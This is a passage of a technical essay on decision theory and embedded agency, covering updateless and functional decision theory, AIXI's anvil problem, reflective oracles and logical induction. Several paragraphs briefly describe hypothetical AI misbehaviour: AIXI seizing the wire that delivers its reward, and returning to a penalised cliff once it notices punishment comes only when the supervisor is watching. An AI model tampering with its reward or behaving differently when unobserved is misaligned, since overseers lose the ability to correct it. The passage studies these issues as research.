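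MacAskill thought the standard of prior expected utility failed even in ordinary life. If he once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since learned that he prefers hummus, he should choose hummus. Demski agreed that he should, but pointed out that an updateless agent would also choose hummus, because the policy "eat whichever I turn out to like" has higher expected utility under the prior than "eat avocado".

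Demski's replies show that the updateless standard is coherent, but they don't give the person facing the bomb a reason to accept it. She knows she is in the one case in 10^24. The two sides dispute whether she should still act on the policy that is best for all the cases, and neither has an argument from premises the other accepts.

The critics raise a stronger objection when they ask what it means for a decision function to have a different output. A function's output is logically necessary, so an agent considering a different one must imagine that a mathematical truth is false. Schwarz notes that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption, including that the opaque box holds a round square. MacAskill adds that whether two machines run the same algorithm depends on interpretation. For example, a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer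 may be computing something different, or its users may write positive numbers that way.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks an account of how to reason from logically false suppositions. They consider the difficulty technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. This comparison helps while an agent doesn't yet know its own output, and later work on logical inductors made such uncertainty precise. But the comparison doesn't explain how an agent can suppose something it can already disprove. The gap matters less if the problem specifies how the predictor responds to each policy, as Nesov's does.

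Functional decision theory eventually appeared in a leading philosophy journal. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) offers new counterexamples to both older theories, including one in which the best action is causally dominated, meaning that some other action does at least as well whatever the state of the world. The title comes from a story in which Death waits in whichever city he predicts a man will visit. A causal reasoner who leans towards Damascus concludes that Aleppo is safer, but once he leans towards Aleppo, he concludes that Damascus is safer. A functional reasoner assumes that Death will predict him correctly either way, so he doesn't make the journey.

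### Predictors that could exist

MacAskill also objected that most ways of predicting people don't involve running their algorithm. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, a predictor could beat chance by asking where a player came from. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, an agent following it would treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory.

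In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) describes versions of Newcomb's problem that someone could actually run as experiments. In these, the predictor relies on statistical patterns and is right often enough for evidential theorists to take one box, but Neal argues that people should take both. He thinks near-perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the player's thoughts. A player who accepts that such a simulation would be conscious can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real player's box, so causal decision theory also recommends taking one box.

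Together, these arguments remove much of the disagreement about Newcomb's problem. Causal and functional agents both take two boxes if the predictor relies on statistics, and both take one if it simulates them. Neal's reasoning even gives the updateless answer to counterfactual mugging, if Omega makes its prediction on heads by simulating a person who sees tails. Anyone asked for $100 then has an even chance of being that simulation, so paying is equally likely to earn the real person $10,000 or cost them $100, which again averages $4,950. This works only if the simulated person cares about the real person's money. It also requires assigning a probability to "I am the simulation", the kind of probability Dai had hoped to avoid.

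Researchers have also begun to test learning systems on these problems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gave an agent the rules of Newcomb's problem with predictors of varying accuracy, and the agent consistently chose the best policy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) examines whether language models cooperate more when given signs that their partner resembles them. It measures resemblance partly by how often two models give the same answers to questions about Newcomb-like problems; random answers would agree about 34% of the time.

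The philosophical argument has changed less. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) argues that people would do worse by adopting the theory if, for example, a government tortured everyone who believed it. A commenter replied that the same could happen to believers in any theory. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse between fixed intuitions and suggests treating the theory as an account of commitment. MacAskill made a similar proposal in 2019, distinguishing the best act from the best kind of person to be. In his view, a good person may have a rational disposition that leads to some irrational acts.

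In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023), Dai himself wrote that he was no longer sure the theory was on the right track. The theory doesn't allow for agents like humans, who can't inspect their own source code and seem to care more about themselves than about their copies.

He also described a puzzle about mixed populations. Suppose two updateless agents and one causal agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, for the same rewards as in the earlier example, without knowing which kind of agent they face. If the updateless agents cooperate, they earn 3 against each other and nothing against the causal agent, an average of 1.5. This is better than the 1 they would earn if they both defected, so they cooperate. The causal agent defects and earns 5 every time, so it has no reason to become updateless.

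## Agents that are part of the world they predict

An agent that follows updateless decision theory considers programs that may contain its own algorithm, and works out what would happen wherever that algorithm runs. AIXI has no such hypotheses. It is outside the world it predicts, like someone playing a video game who sees only the screen and presses buttons. Any AI that people build will be part of the world, running on a machine that other objects can damage or destroy. A robot running AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen, which Yudkowsky called the anvil problem.

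### Dropping the anvil

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the argument in a series of LessWrong posts in 2013 and 2014, most fully in *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014). Suppose a computer powerful enough to run AIXI is installed in a robot with a camera, an arm and a wire that carries rewards. One of AIXI's environment programs may describe the room, the anvil and the robot's computer in complete physical detail, but the program receives AIXI's actions as input from outside. AIXI's formula also takes a maximum at every future cycle, which amounts to assuming that AIXI will keep choosing the best available action until its lifetime ends. As a result, none of the environment programs includes an event that changes or stops AIXI's own calculation.

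To evaluate dropping the anvil, AIXI can only compare what the programs output afterwards. Some output the same camera view of the lab as before, while others output a black picture and a reward of zero from then on. Suppose 100 cycles remain and ordinary work gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle, or 50 in total. Let w be the probability that a smashed computer leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle, with the reward always zero otherwise. Dropping the anvil then has an expected reward of 100 × w, so AIXI drops it only if w is above one half. AIXI can therefore avoid the anvil without any concept of death, as long as it assigns enough probability to the reward staying at zero.

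Bensinger argued that the robot wouldn't have enough evidence to predict that the anvil would end its experience. Its experience so far is a varied stream in which bad spells have always ended. A program that continues the stream in the same way is shorter than one that does so until the anvil falls and then outputs zeros forever. A Solomonoff predictor might well predict an end after a gradual decline, for example by continuing 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 with 2 and then only zeros. But a robot's experience is unlikely to decline so regularly before a fatal fall.

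A statistician who commented as Cyan thought the programs' lengths favoured the opposite prediction. A program that simulates physics and prints the voltage on the camera's wire will predict a dead wire after the anvil falls, while a program that predicts a continuing picture needs an extra instruction. This seems right for the camera and the reward wire. Cyan defended AIXI again in the comments on a later post by Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, but eventually found a flaw in the defence. However accurate the simulation is, AIXI supplies the robot's next action from outside it at every cycle, so simulated damage can spread from the anvil to the wire that carries observations but can't affect how AIXI chooses the next action. AIXI might therefore learn to protect its camera, but Soares said in the same discussion that it wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting the memory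 it uses to reason.

Bensinger described two related faults in AIXI. Its preferences concern only its own inputs, so it has a reason to seize the wire that delivers its reward, as Dai had argued in 2002. It also has no reason to upgrade its computer to reason better, because none of its hypotheses connects its hardware with the quality of its choices.

Bensinger and Yudkowsky wanted to replace Solomonoff induction with what they called naturalized induction, good inductive reasoning for an agent that is a physical part of the world. Bensinger's sketch combines a hypothesis about the laws and contents of the universe with a bridge hypothesis, which links physical events in that universe to the agent's data, for example by identifying a 1 in its input with a charge on a particular transistor. The prior would favour simple universes and simple bridges. AIXI's bridge is fixed, because each of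 its hypotheses is a program and its data are always whatever that program prints. An agent that could revise its bridge might watch other computers break and infer what a similar accident would do to its own reasoning.

Bensinger admitted that nobody had shown such a prior would lead to better results. One reader objected that a bridge only postpones the problem, since something still has to mark one end of the bridge as the self.

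### The case for AIXI

Much of Bensinger's dialogue concerns a proposal by Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI, to train the agent to avoid danger. A supervisor would lower the reward a little whenever the robot lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Xia argues that AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, so after being penalized for eight dangerous things it should recognize a ninth.

Bensinger first answers that AIXI would learn only what its supervisor considers dangerous, so it would miss any danger the supervisor doesn't notice. Small punishments also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. If AIXI gives a 1% probability to a reward of 1,000, it expects a reward of 10 from jumping, which outweighs a punishment of 1 for going near the edge. Xia proposes teaching it to expect a much larger punishment. But AIXI may notice that punishments come only when the supervisor's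 hand is near the button, and go back to the cliff when nobody is watching.

Three anonymous specialists on AIXI commented on drafts, and one of them gave a strong defence of it. The specialist argued that any agent, including a person, may drop an anvil on itself if it hasn't yet learned that anvils are dangerous. Parents supervise their children for this reason, and AIXI might be easier to supervise than a teenager because it explores no more than is rational. The specialist even welcomed the lack of a guarantee that AIXI will eventually do well in every environment, because its operators might be able to keep it holding a view of the world that fits everything it sees but that it would give up if it acted differently. With Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, the same weakness traps AIXI in a foolish policy.

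The specialist also argued that AIXI can consider changes to its own chip. Suppose that from cycle 718 onwards, damage to the chip makes the robot do one thing whenever AIXI selects another. This is a different environment, and AIXI already has a hypothesis that includes the change if a computer can calculate it. Another commenter extended the argument to worlds in which AIXI's outputs stop mattering and a successor program takes over the robot.

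Alex Mennen, who had proposed a variant of AIXI with preferences about its environment, accepted that such hypotheses exist but doubted that they would help. The successor has to be computable, so it can't be a slightly modified AIXI. And before the first modification, AIXI has no evidence that would make these hypotheses more probable than simpler ones.

A commenter called itaibn0 suggested a way to provide the missing evidence. AIXI would run on several machines in different cities, all sharing their data. Whenever someone destroyed a machine, the cameras and arms in that city would stop working. After a few such losses, AIXI should predict that losing every machine would leave it unable to earn any reward. This is the best answer to the anvil problem itself, because it gives the agent experience of being partly destroyed. itaibn0 acknowledged that it might not cover other changes, such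 as cutting the cables between the machines.

Hutter also seems to think the problem won't matter in practice, according to Cole Wyeth, an AIXI researcher who discussed it with him. In Hutter's view, an agent that can watch its own hand writing on paper will build a model of its hardware from such observations. Wyeth added that this model might leave out the part that produces and stores the agent's actions. Cyan's simulation couldn't reach that part either. The defenders therefore have a good answer to the claim that AIXI would destroy itself, but not to the claim that it can't represent damage to its own reasoning.

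### Missing probability

Bensinger also claimed that a standard Solomonoff predictor has no hypotheses in which its data end. Wyeth later pointed out in a comment that it does have them, because some programs run forever without printing anything more. If such programs have 10% of the weight, the probabilities of the next symbol add up to only 0.9. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, instead of rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1. They showed that dying is then equivalent to moving to a state where the reward is zero forever, and that an agent whose rewards are all negative will therefore seek death.

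*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, offers another interpretation. Programs that stop producing output make no further predictions, so perhaps the agent should treat the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next. One cautious way to do this is to assume the worst possible continuation.

The paper's example has a safe action that always gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, there is a 50% chance that the data end before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half in the first cycle, a quarter in the second, and so on. The table shows the total value of always taking each action, and its middle column shows the totals after subtracting 3 from every reward.

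| Action | Silence means death; rewards 1 and 2 | Silence means death; rewards −2 and −1 | Silence means ignorance; rewards 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Risky | 2/3 | −1/3 | 4/3 |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward would make no difference to an agent that couldn't die, but here it makes the agent prefer the risky action. Treating silence as ignorance has the same effect, because the worst reward in this example is 1, which is more than the zero reward for death. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the two interpretations agree.

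AIXI can represent the end of its data as missing probability, so Bensinger was wrong that it cannot, but nothing in the mathematics links that end to events that would destroy the agent, such as a falling anvil. Wyeth and his co-author know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death, though they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

The same paper also makes AIXI less dependent on rewards by letting the agent maximize any continuous function of its whole history of actions and observations. This partly answers Dai's 2002 complaint, because a designer no longer needs a reward channel that the agent could seize. But if a clean floor and a covered camera lens can produce the same history, any function of that history will give them the same value.

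### Games that depend on an agent's code

Soares looked for a failure that no amount of training could prevent. In 2014 he described a game in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots move, carry cargo and inspect each other's programs. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another called Omega is willing to swap it for cargo worth $100. Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it looks only at the first eight registers of Rob's memory. It makes the swap if they contain a short program that is certain to drop Rob's cargo and then wait.

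A tiny program written for this game gets the $100 cargo every time. AIXItl can't, however often the game repeats, because it would have to overwrite its own code to pass the inspection, and it controls only the register that holds its output.

Giving AIXItl access to all its registers would let it do that, but after the first change it might no longer be AIXItl, and Hutter's guarantees would not apply. One commenter proposed that the robot back up AIXItl, run the temporary program it had chosen, and then restore AIXItl. Soares accepted that some variant might win but didn't know which of AIXItl's good properties would survive. The commenter itaibn0 blamed the wiring between AIXItl and the robot, and pointed out that people can't rewrite their brains at will either.

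Soares's second game is less artificial. Rob and Omega get 2 each if they cooperate. With a long calculation, Rob can find a way to cheat that earns him 3 and leaves Omega with nothing. Omega can protect itself by defecting, which gives each of them 1, and it does so whenever it detects the heat of a long calculation from Rob's computer. Rob should therefore avoid thinking hard. In Rob's place, AIXItl always gets 1, because it runs through a vast number of programs in every cycle and can't stop.

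Hutter's theorem compares agents that affect the world only through their chosen outputs. A physical computer also affects the world through its heat, its running time and the contents of its memory. Both games therefore fall outside the theorem, as Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge did, and do not contradict it.

### Had Dai already solved it?

Dai asked whether Bensinger was spending a lot of time writing up a solved problem. Dai noted that mathematical truths have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. A decision algorithm's output for a given input is also a mathematical fact, so it has consequences wherever a physical object runs the algorithm. An updateless agent can consider what would follow if its algorithm gave a particular output, and it needs no special rule linking its experiences to the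 world.

Another commenter applied this to the anvil. If the agent smashes the only computer that runs its algorithm, its later choices will not affect anything. An agent with goals in the outside world will usually count that as a loss, and will count an upgrade that lets its algorithm control more of the world as a gain.

Yudkowsky replied that the theory might supply one part of the answer. It doesn't specify a prior over universes, how an agent should recognize its own computation in a description of atoms, or how the agent can reason about large objects without simulating every atom in them. Even the step that Dai relied on needs the "mathematical intuition subroutine", which nobody had built. Yudkowsky also asked what happens when the agent gets a new sensor, since under the theory the agent chooses a map from sensory inputs to actions. Dai thought that was a minor difficulty, because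 a separate component could convert any sensor's data into a standard format.

Dai agreed that the prior was an open problem and expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to remove some of the others. He argued that reducing a problem to one that researchers must solve anyway counts as solving it. Bensinger answered that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or researchers learn something new from merging them. Dai's reduction meets the second condition, since it explains why an agent with no special rule about death would protect its computer. But the explanation works only if the agent can tell which physical objects run its algorithm, and that is much of what Bensinger meant by naturalized induction.

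### From the threads to technical papers

Academics had reached some of these problems first. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave four variants of AIXI access to an imaginary "delusion box" that could rewrite their observations. All but the knowledge-seeking variant used it constantly. Ring and Orseau's 2012 paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the boundary between agent and environment altogether. In its most extreme version, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and the universe can overwrite those bits like any others. Soares and Benja Fallenstein, also of MIRI, took up this model in their work on self-modifying agents.

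Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the extreme version seems to capture every problem an agent faces from being part of the world it predicts. But they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

In a 2015 technical report on realistic world-models, Soares turned the LessWrong argument into a research problem. Solomonoff had asked how to predict data from an unknown program, whereas Soares asked how an agent could use its data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent itself. He left the question open, but his colleagues were already working on one part of it, how an agent could reason about others as powerful as itself.

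AIXI can't predict a world that contains itself, because none of its hypotheses includes an agent like it. Giving the hypotheses more computing power doesn't help if the agent needs still more power to consider them. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano avoided this regress in 2015 with what they called a reflective oracle.

An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, where M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

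Allowing the oracle to answer at random prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is a case where random answers are allowed. Fallenstein and her colleagues proved that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently, using the same kind of fixed-point theorem that John Nash used to show that games have equilibria.

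Two programs, A and B, can use the oracle to reason about each other. Each chooses heads or tails. A wins $2 if both choose heads and $1 if both choose tails, while B wins $1 if they differ. Heads is better for A if B chooses heads with probability above 1/3, so A queries the oracle about whether B does. Tails is better for B if A chooses heads with probability above 1/2, so B queries the oracle about whether A does.

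No pair of definite answers is consistent. If A were certain to choose heads, B would choose tails, and A would then do better with tails. If A were certain to choose tails, B would choose heads, and A would then do better with heads. The oracle therefore has to answer at random, so that A chooses heads exactly half the time and B exactly a third of the time. This is the game-theoretic equilibrium, and neither program has to simulate the other to reach it.

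A version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle can work out its own best action by consulting the same oracle, so its hypotheses can contain the agent itself. It can therefore consider an exact copy of itself as an opponent, which AIXI could not. This also resolves half of Mennen's objection, because the successor that takes over the robot can now be as powerful as the original agent. But the oracle still gives the agent no reason to think such a takeover likely before one has happened, so the other half of the objection stands.

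In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that a computer can approximate a reflective oracle with guesses that eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody has proved as good a result for exact AIXI, and they call the reflective version excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Its main weakness, in their view, is that it still has unlimited computing power. A faster computer wouldn't help it, so it isn't clear how it would handle improvements to itself.

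In 2018 Demski and Scott Garrabrant gathered these questions in *Embedded Agency*, an illustrated series of posts. They contrasted Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of parts that may work against each other, and any successor she builds may be smarter than she is. The series connected the anvil problem to decision theory, the design of trustworthy successors and the danger of subsystems with their own goals. It also gave the field the term "embedded agent".

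### What mathematicians have proved since

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to treat its actions as more data, so that the universal prior predicts a single sequence of alternating actions and observations. People usually assumed this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of the approach, so they studied such an agent and named it joint AIXI.

They tested joint AIXI on about the simplest environment possible, in which each observation is a copy of the action just taken. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, because "copy the action" is a short program that is never wrong. They proved that joint AIXI can take an infinite sequence of actions during which it never becomes reliably confident in the rule. Its hypotheses have to predict the actions too, and some that predict the actions correctly output nothing when an observation is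 due. The probability of the correct observation therefore keeps dropping below one, though almost none of the lost probability goes to the wrong observation.

The repair is to rescale the predictions at each step so that they add up to one, as Solomonoff did. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled predictor eventually learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that this extends to environments with random events, but the question is open. Nobody knows, either, whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure. No computable rule generates them, and the proof assumes an adversary who picks them. So the theorem confirms that AIXI's usual guarantees don't carry over when its actions become part of the prediction, but it doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly. (Wyeth and Hutter leave aside what they consider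 more extreme departures from AIXI, such as updateless decision theory and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism.)

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, how it learns, and all other agents. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and each action it takes is evidence about which universe it is in.

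This changes how it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let c be the probability that the opponent makes the same choice. With the same rewards as before, cooperating has an expected reward of 3c and defecting has an expected reward of c + 5(1 − c). An agent that treats its choice as evidence of the opponent's choice therefore cooperates if c is above 5/7, or about 71%.

The universal prior gives such an agent some reason to expect a match. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 2,000, but two copies take little more than 1,000. Universes with similar agents therefore have shorter programs and more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior an agent's behaviour always carries some information about the rest of its universe. In the earlier example, AIXI needed a round of play to learn that its opponent's moves matched its own. This agent can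 have some expectation of a match before the first round, though the proof doesn't show that the probability it assigns will reach 71%.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if the true universe is among the hypotheses, such agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Each agent's predictions of what will happen become accurate, but its beliefs about actions it never tries may still be false, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. The agents also reason according to evidential decision theory, which critics of that theory will regard as a fault. Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as a model for current AI systems built on networks that predict actions and observations together.

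Of these proposals, this one comes closest to what Bensinger asked for. A universe in which a falling anvil changes the agent's later actions is now an ordinary hypothesis. Bensinger and Cyan disagreed about whether the agent would give that hypothesis enough probability before the first anvil falls. Their disagreement remains, because a theorem about what an agent learns in the long run can't settle it.

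Soares's games also remain unsolved. Reflective oracles and universal priors describe agents with unlimited computing power, so the theory doesn't account for the drawbacks of computation or for what particular registers contain. An agent that has to keep its computer cool must decide which calculations to skip, so it will be uncertain even about facts that follow from what it already knows.

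## Probabilities for unproved mathematics

An agent that skips some calculations will be unsure of their results, and standard probability theory doesn't allow for that kind of doubt. Suppose Anna knows which program a computer is running but not what it will print. She may be unsure because the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see. Or she may know the input but not have worked out the answer, for example if the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls the first kind of uncertainty empirical and the second logical. Anna can remove the second kind by thinking, without observing anything new.

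Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so any statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Every theorem must get a probability of one and every refutable statement zero, a requirement that philosophers call logical omniscience. Nobody meets this requirement, since someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give a 10% probability that it is a 7, and mathematicians often have good evidence for a conjecture before anyone has proved it.

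The argument from bets relies on the same unreasonable requirement. If Anna will buy or sell a ticket on the digit for 10 cents, a bookmaker who has looked up the digit can choose the side on which she is certain to lose. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a reasoner can avoid every such bet only by knowing all of logic.

### From Good to Garber

The British statistician I. J. Good described the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of consistency for reasoners with limited time. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman worked out how a reasoner with unlimited time would assign consistent probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language. He also wanted a general claim such as "every number has this property" to become certain in the limit as the reasoner checks all its instances.

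Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, suggested in 1967 that people's probabilities need to respect an implication only once they have proved it. His rule permits Anna's 10%, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what to believe before the proof is found. Under the same rule, Anna could just as well say 99%.

Daniel Garber came to the subject in 1983 through a puzzle about old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein's general relativity accounted for the difference in 1915, physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. But the shift was already known, so its probability was one, and conditioning on something with a probability of one leaves all other probabilities unchanged. Garber answered that physicists had learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the observed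 orbit. Only someone who isn't logically omniscient can learn such a fact. Eells later found flaws in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's proposal.

### Why decision theory needed an answer

The question came up on LessWrong through decision theory. Dai's updateless agent has to know how the world would turn out under each policy, and Dai left this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that nobody had written. One alternative was to have the agent search for proofs instead of using probabilities.

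Such an agent might have to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It knows its own code and looks for proofs of statements like "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars". If it first finds a proof of "if I take the ten, I get nothing", it takes the five. That statement is then true, because the agent doesn't take the ten and logic counts a conditional as true when its "if" part is false. Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate, can also supply a proof of it. LessWrong users called this the five-and-ten problem. An agent that is uncertain which note it will take might avoid this problem, because it could compare two outcomes that both have positive probability. It would need probabilities for statements about its own code, which are mathematical statements.

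Abram Demski proposed a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical sentences in 2012. His procedure draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeps each sentence unless it contradicts the ones already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the resulting theory. If a sentence is twice as likely to come up as its negation, and nothing else bears on either, it has a probability of 2/3. This resembles the universal prior, with theories in place of programs. A computer can't always tell whether a set of sentences is contradictory, but it can discard sentences as it finds contradictions, so its estimates eventually approach the right probabilities, though they may be very poor until then.

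In 2013, Hutter and colleagues published another prior over sentences, which met Gaifman's condition on general claims. Will Sawin and Demski proved that no computer can approximate it, even in the limit. The same is true of any belief state that meets Gaifman's condition, satisfies a weak form of consistency and avoids certainty about unproved statements, so a computable method has to give up at least one of these three properties.

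Also in 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a draft on a related obstacle, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, which came out of MIRI workshop discussions. Tarski had shown that a rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences, a theorem Dai had used to argue against the universal prior. The four asked whether a language could at least describe the probabilities of its own sentences.

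Let P(S) be the probability that a system gives to sentence S, and let G be a sentence that says "P(G) is less than 0.5". If the system knew its own probabilities exactly, no value of P(G) would work. At 0.3, the system would know that G is true and should give it a probability of one. At 0.5 or above, it would know that G is false and should give it zero. The draft therefore asks for slightly less than exact knowledge. For any fractions a and b,

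if a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1

Now P(G) can be 0.5. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or within any narrower limits around 0.5, but it assigns only a 50% probability to P(G) being below 0.5. Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single consistent assignment of probabilities can meet this condition for every sentence in the language. The reflective oracles of 2015 avoid paradox in much the same way, by answering at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold. The 2013 proof showed that such probabilities exist but gave no way to calculate them.

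### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction*, a paper by researchers at MIRI, gave a computable method. It imagines a market that opens once a day. Each morning a theorem prover publishes a longer list of theorems. In the paper's standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. The reasoner then sets a price between zero and one dollar for every statement in the language. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if false, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability.

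The traders are computer programs that buy and sell at these prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Many statements will remain undecided for a long time, so the definition needs a way to value shares before anyone knows what they will pay. Call any assignment of "true" and "false" to all statements a world. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every theorem published so far true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A trader's holdings have a definite value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible at the time, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that

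no efficiently computable trader exploits the market

A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is called a logical inductor. Anna may still lose money to a bookmaker who has looked up one digit, even if she meets the criterion. But she can't lose without limit to a strategy that risks only a fixed amount and that a program could carry out in reasonable time.

Suppose that arithmetic proves "A or B" but can't prove or disprove either one individually. The market prices A at 20 cents and B at 30 cents, and a trader buys ten shares of each for a total of $5.

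| World | Value of the shares | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $20 | $15 |
| Only A true | $10 | $5 |
| Only B true | $10 | $5 |
| Neither true | $0 | −$5 |

Until the theorem prover publishes "A or B", all four worlds are plausible and the trader could lose $5. Publication eliminates the last row. The trader can then repeat the purchase every day, gaining at least $5 each time in every plausible world, so a market that kept these prices would violate the criterion. The two prices must eventually add up to at least a dollar. The trader can make this profit without knowing what A or B means, even if neither is ever proved.

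### How the algorithm finds its prices

Prices have to account for the orders that traders will place, but those orders depend on the prices. For example, a trader might buy the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so there is no price at which the trader does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously as prices change. This guarantees that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

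The algorithm lists all the efficient traders by pairing every program with every time limit, and admits the first n on day n. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world. It adds up all the orders as if they came from a single firm, giving trader number k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the firm's losses can never exceed $2.

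Next the algorithm looks for prices that leave the firm with nothing to gain. Consider the rule

new price = old price + number of shares the firm would buy at the old price

where sales count as negative purchases and any result below zero or above one is moved to the nearer limit. The rule is continuous and turns each list of prices between zero and one into another such list. By a theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, at least one list must stay the same. At those prices, the firm either leaves a statement alone, buys it for a full dollar or sells it for nothing, and none of these can earn a profit in any world.

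For example, suppose two traders buy and sell shares in one statement. At price p, the first wants 0.8 − p shares and has a weight of 1/2, while the second wants 0.2 − p shares and has a weight of 1/4. At 60 cents, the first buys a tenth of a share after weighting and the second sells a tenth, so the firm makes no net trade. This price is an average of the two traders' valuations, weighted towards the first.

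In general the computer can only approximate the fixed point. It tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm could gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so the firm's total gain stays below $1. If any one trader could win without limit, the firm would too, because the other traders can't lose more than $2 between them. Since the firm's gain is limited, no trader exploits the market.

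The same argument shows how loose the guarantee is. A copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars can win up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars before the limit applies. With a $1 budget, that is about $6,100 for the tenth trader and about $8 × 10^30 for the hundredth. The order of the list therefore works somewhat like a prior, since the market can keep making mistakes for a very long time if only traders far down the list would exploit them.

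The market idea also had academic predecessors. In the 2000s, Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer developed defensive forecasting, which chooses each forecast so that a gambler with a continuous strategy can't profit from it. In 2012, Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used a betting market as a learning algorithm. *Logical Induction* extended such methods to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about the market itself.

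### What the criterion guarantees

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same result, gives the intuition behind most of the theorems. If a program can efficiently find a pattern in logic that the prices don't reflect, a trader can use it to make money. No trader can do so forever, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

The first theorem is that every price converges and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at 40, sell it at 60 and repeat this forever. In the limit, every theorem has a price of one dollar and every refutable statement has a price of zero. The logical inductor thus approaches the omniscience that ordinary probability theory requires from the start.

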